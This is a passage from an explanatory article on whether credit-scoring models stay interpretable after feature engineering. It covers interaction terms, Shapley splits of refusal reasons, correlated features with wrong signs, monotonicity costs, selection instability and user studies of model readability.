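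An additive model that receives 24 monthly balances as separate variables can learn a curve for each month, but it can't easily learn that a balance has risen for six months in a row. An analyst can compute that as one feature. Tree ensembles benefit from such features too, so adding them won't necessarily narrow the accuracy gap.

Someone also has to check the learned curves, which can contain dips that reflect a few unusual borrowers. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann reports that doctors correctly judged 83% of statements about such models' risk curves and usually felt certain of their answers. How well they interpreted a model depended on how complicated its curves were.

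## Does a linear model stay explainable after feature engineering?

A linear model with engineered features is still easy to calculate and audit, but it is harder to interpret than a plain one. In a plain linear model, a single coefficient gives the whole effect of a variable. Thresholds and interactions spread that effect over several coefficients, so a lender explaining a refusal must make some of the same choices as with a tree ensemble. Interpretation is only slightly harder if a few terms share a variable, but the difficulty grows quickly as more do.

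### One late payment, several terms

On the Kaggle data, PLTR selected about 40 terms, while plain logistic regression has 11 (a constant and one weight for each of the ten variables). Dumitrescu and colleagues report the ten strongest rules, many of which reuse the same variables, on late payments and credit utilisation.

Suppose a smaller model of this kind has four terms that involve late payments. The table shows how much an applicant's first late payment adds to the log-odds of default.

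| Term | Weight | Low utilisation, higher income | High utilisation, higher income | High utilisation, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of late payments | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| At least one late payment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Late payment and utilisation above 60% | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late payment and income up to 30,000 euros | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total effect | | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

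The first late payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.2 for the safest of these applicants and by 5.0 for the riskiest. A second one multiplies them by only 1.2 for every applicant, because the other three terms already apply. Someone who looked up the coefficient for the number of late payments would find 0.2 and badly underestimate the effect of the first late payment.

The lender can still find the exact effect for any applicant by adding at most four numbers. It could also publish the totals instead of the separate terms, as in the last row. That works for two interactions, but if late payments interacted with five yes-no conditions, the row would need up to 32 entries.

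### Stating the reason when two variables combine

In the earlier example, the lender's default rates are 2% for borrowers with neither problem, 4% with high utilisation alone, 6% with arrears alone and 30% with both. If the lender refuses anyone whose default risk is above 8%, it refuses an applicant with both problems. That applicant's log-odds of default are about 3.0 higher than those of a borrower with neither problem. Utilisation adds 0.71, arrears add 1.14, and the product term adds 1.19, which can't be attributed to either variable alone.

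The lender could name the pair, for example "high card utilisation together with arrears". This describes the model accurately. Some applicants might work out that fixing one problem would help a lot, but others will think they must fix both.

It could also split the points. Nair and colleagues derive the Shapley split for a product term with weight b₁₂. The first variable receives

$$\tfrac12\,b_{12}\,(x_1^D-x_1^A)(x_2^D+x_2^A)$$

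where D again marks the declined applicant and A the reference. The second variable's share has the same form with the variables swapped. In this example each gets half of 1.19, so utilisation accounts for 1.3 of the difference and arrears for 1.7. The halves aren't always equal when the features are numbers. If a model multiplies utilisation by missed payments with a weight of 1.5, and the applicant has 80% and two missed payments against a reference of 40% and none, utilisation gets 0.6 and missed payments get 1.8.

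The split ranks the reasons, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should change. Subtracting utilisation's 1.3 from the applicant's log-odds gives a default risk of 10%, still above the limit. But paying down the card would subtract 1.9, because the product term would also disappear, and the risk would fall to 6%. The applicant would have been approved after fixing either problem alone.

If the lender reports only the larger share, the notice lists only the arrears. The applicant may then wait for the arrears to drop off the credit file, which can take years, even though paying down the card would have been enough. A US lender would also risk breaking the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

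The most useful notice would list both variables and add that the lender would have approved the application with lower utilisation or without arrears. US law doesn't require this addition, though the EU's Court of Justice has suggested something similar.

An engineered linear model still has one practical advantage if its interactions involve no more than two variables each. The lender can then calculate every variable's share from four predictions per pair of variables. For 20 variables, that is 760 simple predictions, which an examiner can repeat in a spreadsheet. A model of unknown structure would require predictions for over a million hybrid applicants.

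Another approach avoids splitting altogether. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, an additive model that can give a variable several curves and uses other variables to decide which one applies. In the lender's case, high utilisation would add 0.71 for people without arrears and 1.90 for people with them. Each variable then has a single contribution for each applicant, and the leading reason for this refusal is utilisation, at 1.90 against 1.14 for arrears.

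However, the lender could instead give arrears the two values, 1.14 and 2.33, and leave utilisation at 0.71. The predictions would be the same, but arrears would become the leading reason. CALM's software selects the version that best reproduces a black-box model, regardless of which reason is fairer to the applicant.

### Correlated features and wrong signs

Feature engineering almost always creates correlated features, because a rule about utilisation above 60% overlaps with utilisation itself and with every other rule that uses it. When two features are nearly identical, the data determine their combined weight well but not how to divide it between them.

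Suppose a model's risk score adds 1.4 for each late payment in the past 12 months and subtracts 0.6 for each one in the past 24 months. A late payment in the past year falls in both counts, so it adds a sensible 0.8. But a single late payment 18 months ago subtracts 0.6, which makes that borrower look safer than someone who has never paid late, a result the lender could not justify to the person with the clean record.

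*$L_0$ Feature Selection via Monte Carlo Tree Search in High-Dimensional Financial Regression* (2026) points out that limiting the number of features without shrinking the weights still allows large, opposing weights on correlated variables. Brunholm and colleagues checked that the signs of their coefficients agreed with credit intuition. This check is quick with only three variables.

When rules overlap, the analyst has to check their total effect, because a negative weight on one rule can be harmless. If the pair rule for late payments and high utilisation had a weight of −0.2 instead of 0.5, a first late payment would still add at least 0.6 for everyone. A second problem would just add less for people who already had one. Forcing every coefficient to be positive would exclude this reasonable pattern.

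The best measurements of how much sign constraints reduce a model's performance come from boosted trees. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted models with and without these constraints on five public data sets. The table shows the average drop in score across three boosting programs, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's score.

| Data | Variables constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
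|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German loans | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The constraints barely reduced accuracy on the two largest data sets. They reduced it more on the Polish data, perhaps because those data consist of 64 financial ratios, many of which overlap. A ratio that is a good sign by itself can be a bad one once the model holds similar ratios fixed. The same thing could happen with a long list of engineered features, though a linear model might lose more or less accuracy than boosted trees do.

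Grouping the reasons doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the predictions. One simulated applicant in the study by Nair and colleagues had an 85.8% risk of default. Taken separately, two counts of late accounts and the amount past due explained 31%, 17% and 29% of the difference from the reference, and credit age explained 27%. A notice with four reasons would have mentioned overdue debts three times. As a group, the three overdue-debt variables explained 76%, followed by credit age at 30%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.) But a reason like "late payments" gives the applicant less to check than a specific count does.

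### When refitting changes the rules

When lenders refit a model on new loans, the list of selected rules can change even if the predictions barely do. The lasso is prone to this because it tends to keep only one of two rules that carry nearly the same information, and adding a few borrowers to the data can change which one it keeps. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) describe this weakness with correlated variables in *A Stable Lasso* and propose adjusting the penalty to favour variables that rank higher on predictive power after allowing for correlation.

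In *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026), a lasso selected four genes for predicting survival. On resampled data it sometimes selected other genes, one of which had a correlation of 0.978 with a gene from the original list. A lender's model could similarly swap a 30-day late-payment count for a 60-day one at its annual update, and the same applicant could then get a different reason for refusal.

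Rules from random ensembles can be even less stable. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) found in *SIRUS* that running RuleFit several times on the same data produced quite different lists of rules because the trees differed. PLTR should vary less between runs because it grows a fixed tree for each variable and pair of variables, but new data can still change its cut-offs and which rules the penalty keeps.

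Their own method, SIRUS, allows splits only at a few preset points, typically the deciles of each variable, and keeps the rules that appear most often across a forest. On records of Titanic passengers it produced seven rules, of which five or six typically recurred when the training data changed. Its AUC was 0.83, noticeably below the random forest's 0.87, though part of the gap comes from having so few rules.

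CALM's structure was also fairly stable. The researchers refitted it five times on each of 24 data sets, and 71% of variables had the same conditions in all five versions. This figure probably overstates the method's stability, because many variables started with no conditions and counted as agreeing if they still had none after refitting.

A lender's model can be accurate and still produce different reasons when it is retrained on different data. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) repeatedly retrained many kinds of model, including lasso and ridge regressions, on different parts of public data sets. The importance rankings of the variables changed more than the predictions did, and more accurate models didn't have more stable rankings. Grouped reasons help here too, because the category on the notice stays the same when two late-payment counts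 swap places in the ranking.

### Jumps between near-identical applicants

Engineered thresholds can also make borderline decisions harder to defend. Suppose the model with four late-payment terms also adds 0.4 for utilisation above 60%. For someone with a late payment, crossing 60% then triggers two rules and adds 0.9 in total. The default risk might be 6% for an applicant at 59% and 14% for an otherwise identical one at 61%.

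Nair and colleagues object to jumps in tree models and binned scorecards, and their objection also applies to linear models with rules. An ensemble spreads its jumps over many cut-offs, so a linear model with a few large rules can be worse in this respect than the ensemble it replaces.

One remedy is to replace the jump with a ramp, for instance from 55% to 65% utilisation, so that the two applicants would differ by 0.18 in log-odds instead of 0.9. The ramp will be slightly wrong if risk does jump at 60%, though smooth curves did about as well as steps in the card fraud data of Raymaekers and colleagues.

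### Can people use a model with more terms?

Researchers measure a model's readability either by counting its parts or by giving people tasks. Billa and colleagues count the terms in a linear model or measure the size of a tree, because human judgements are hard to collect for hundreds of data sets. They class linear models as "decomposable", meaning that a reader can understand each part separately. They also class polynomial regression as decomposable, although it can spread one variable over many terms, so the label is a poor guide to how readable an engineered model is.

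Asking people to perform tasks with a model is more informative. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a study in which people calculated a model's output by hand and then worked out the output for a changed input. The second task answers a question close to the one a refused applicant would ask. Such tasks are difficult even without engineered features. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* reports that skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the output of small logistic regressions from their weights.

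*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments. In total, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, with the weights either visible or hidden. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so the conditions differed almost only in how the model was presented.

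People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. In the first two experiments, those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were worse at this than any other group, including people who saw no weights. They also made the least accurate price estimates. The researchers suspect that the eight-feature model's negative weight on the total number of rooms confused people. The weight was negative because the total number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

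Seeing a model's weights could also make its mistakes harder to spot. Both models overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, since each bathroom added $350,000. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The gap essentially disappeared in a later experiment when a message pointed out the odd layout, which suggests the extra numbers had distracted people.

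These results raise concerns about a model with 40 terms, but the evidence is indirect because the participants were members of the public estimating prices, and none of the models contained interactions. A credit analyst who works with the same scorecard every day would probably do better.

Two small studies did test interactions. The CALM researchers asked 25 people how predicted bike rentals change with the hour of the day. Participants answered 54% of questions correctly with separate curves for different conditions, and 34% with one curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. The 13 more expert participants scored 65% and 31%, so experience didn't make the heatmaps easier to read. The study didn't vary the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference. In *FINCH* (2025), all participants had machine learning experience and all struggled with a chart of interaction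 effects, though three eventually felt they understood it.

How a lender displays an interaction therefore seems to matter as much as whether the model has one. Two columns of points for utilisation, one for people with arrears and one for people without, would probably be easier to use than a separate product term.

Limiting the number of interactions also helps keep the model explainable, but it reduces accuracy. On data where XGBoost beat an additive model without pairwise interactions, CALM closed a median of 17% of the gap in both regression and classification when each curve could depend on one condition. With up to three conditions, it closed 49% in regression and 41% in classification. In regression, the typical number of interactions rose from about two to about ten.

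### Listing, testing and challenging each term

A lender can reply that nobody needs to take in all 40 terms at once. They fit on one page, and an examiner can read them one by one, recalculate any applicant's score and ask why a particular rule is there. Anyone reading the list would notice an oddity like the internet-user rule in Suleri's model, and the lender could delete it, refit the model and report how much accuracy changed.

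The usual significance tests for regression terms assume that the analyst chose the terms in advance, so they are too favourable to rules that the software picked because they fitted the data. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* allowed for this by repeating the selection on resampled data, after which only one of the four chosen genes still had an effect clearly different from zero. A lender can run the same check on its rules and drop those that are rarely selected again.

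This kind of review isn't practical for a forest. Bénard and colleagues estimate that a forest's prediction involves roughly 10,000 operations. Deleting a strange rule would barely change anyone's score, so finding one would tell a reviewer almost nothing about why the lender refused a particular applicant.
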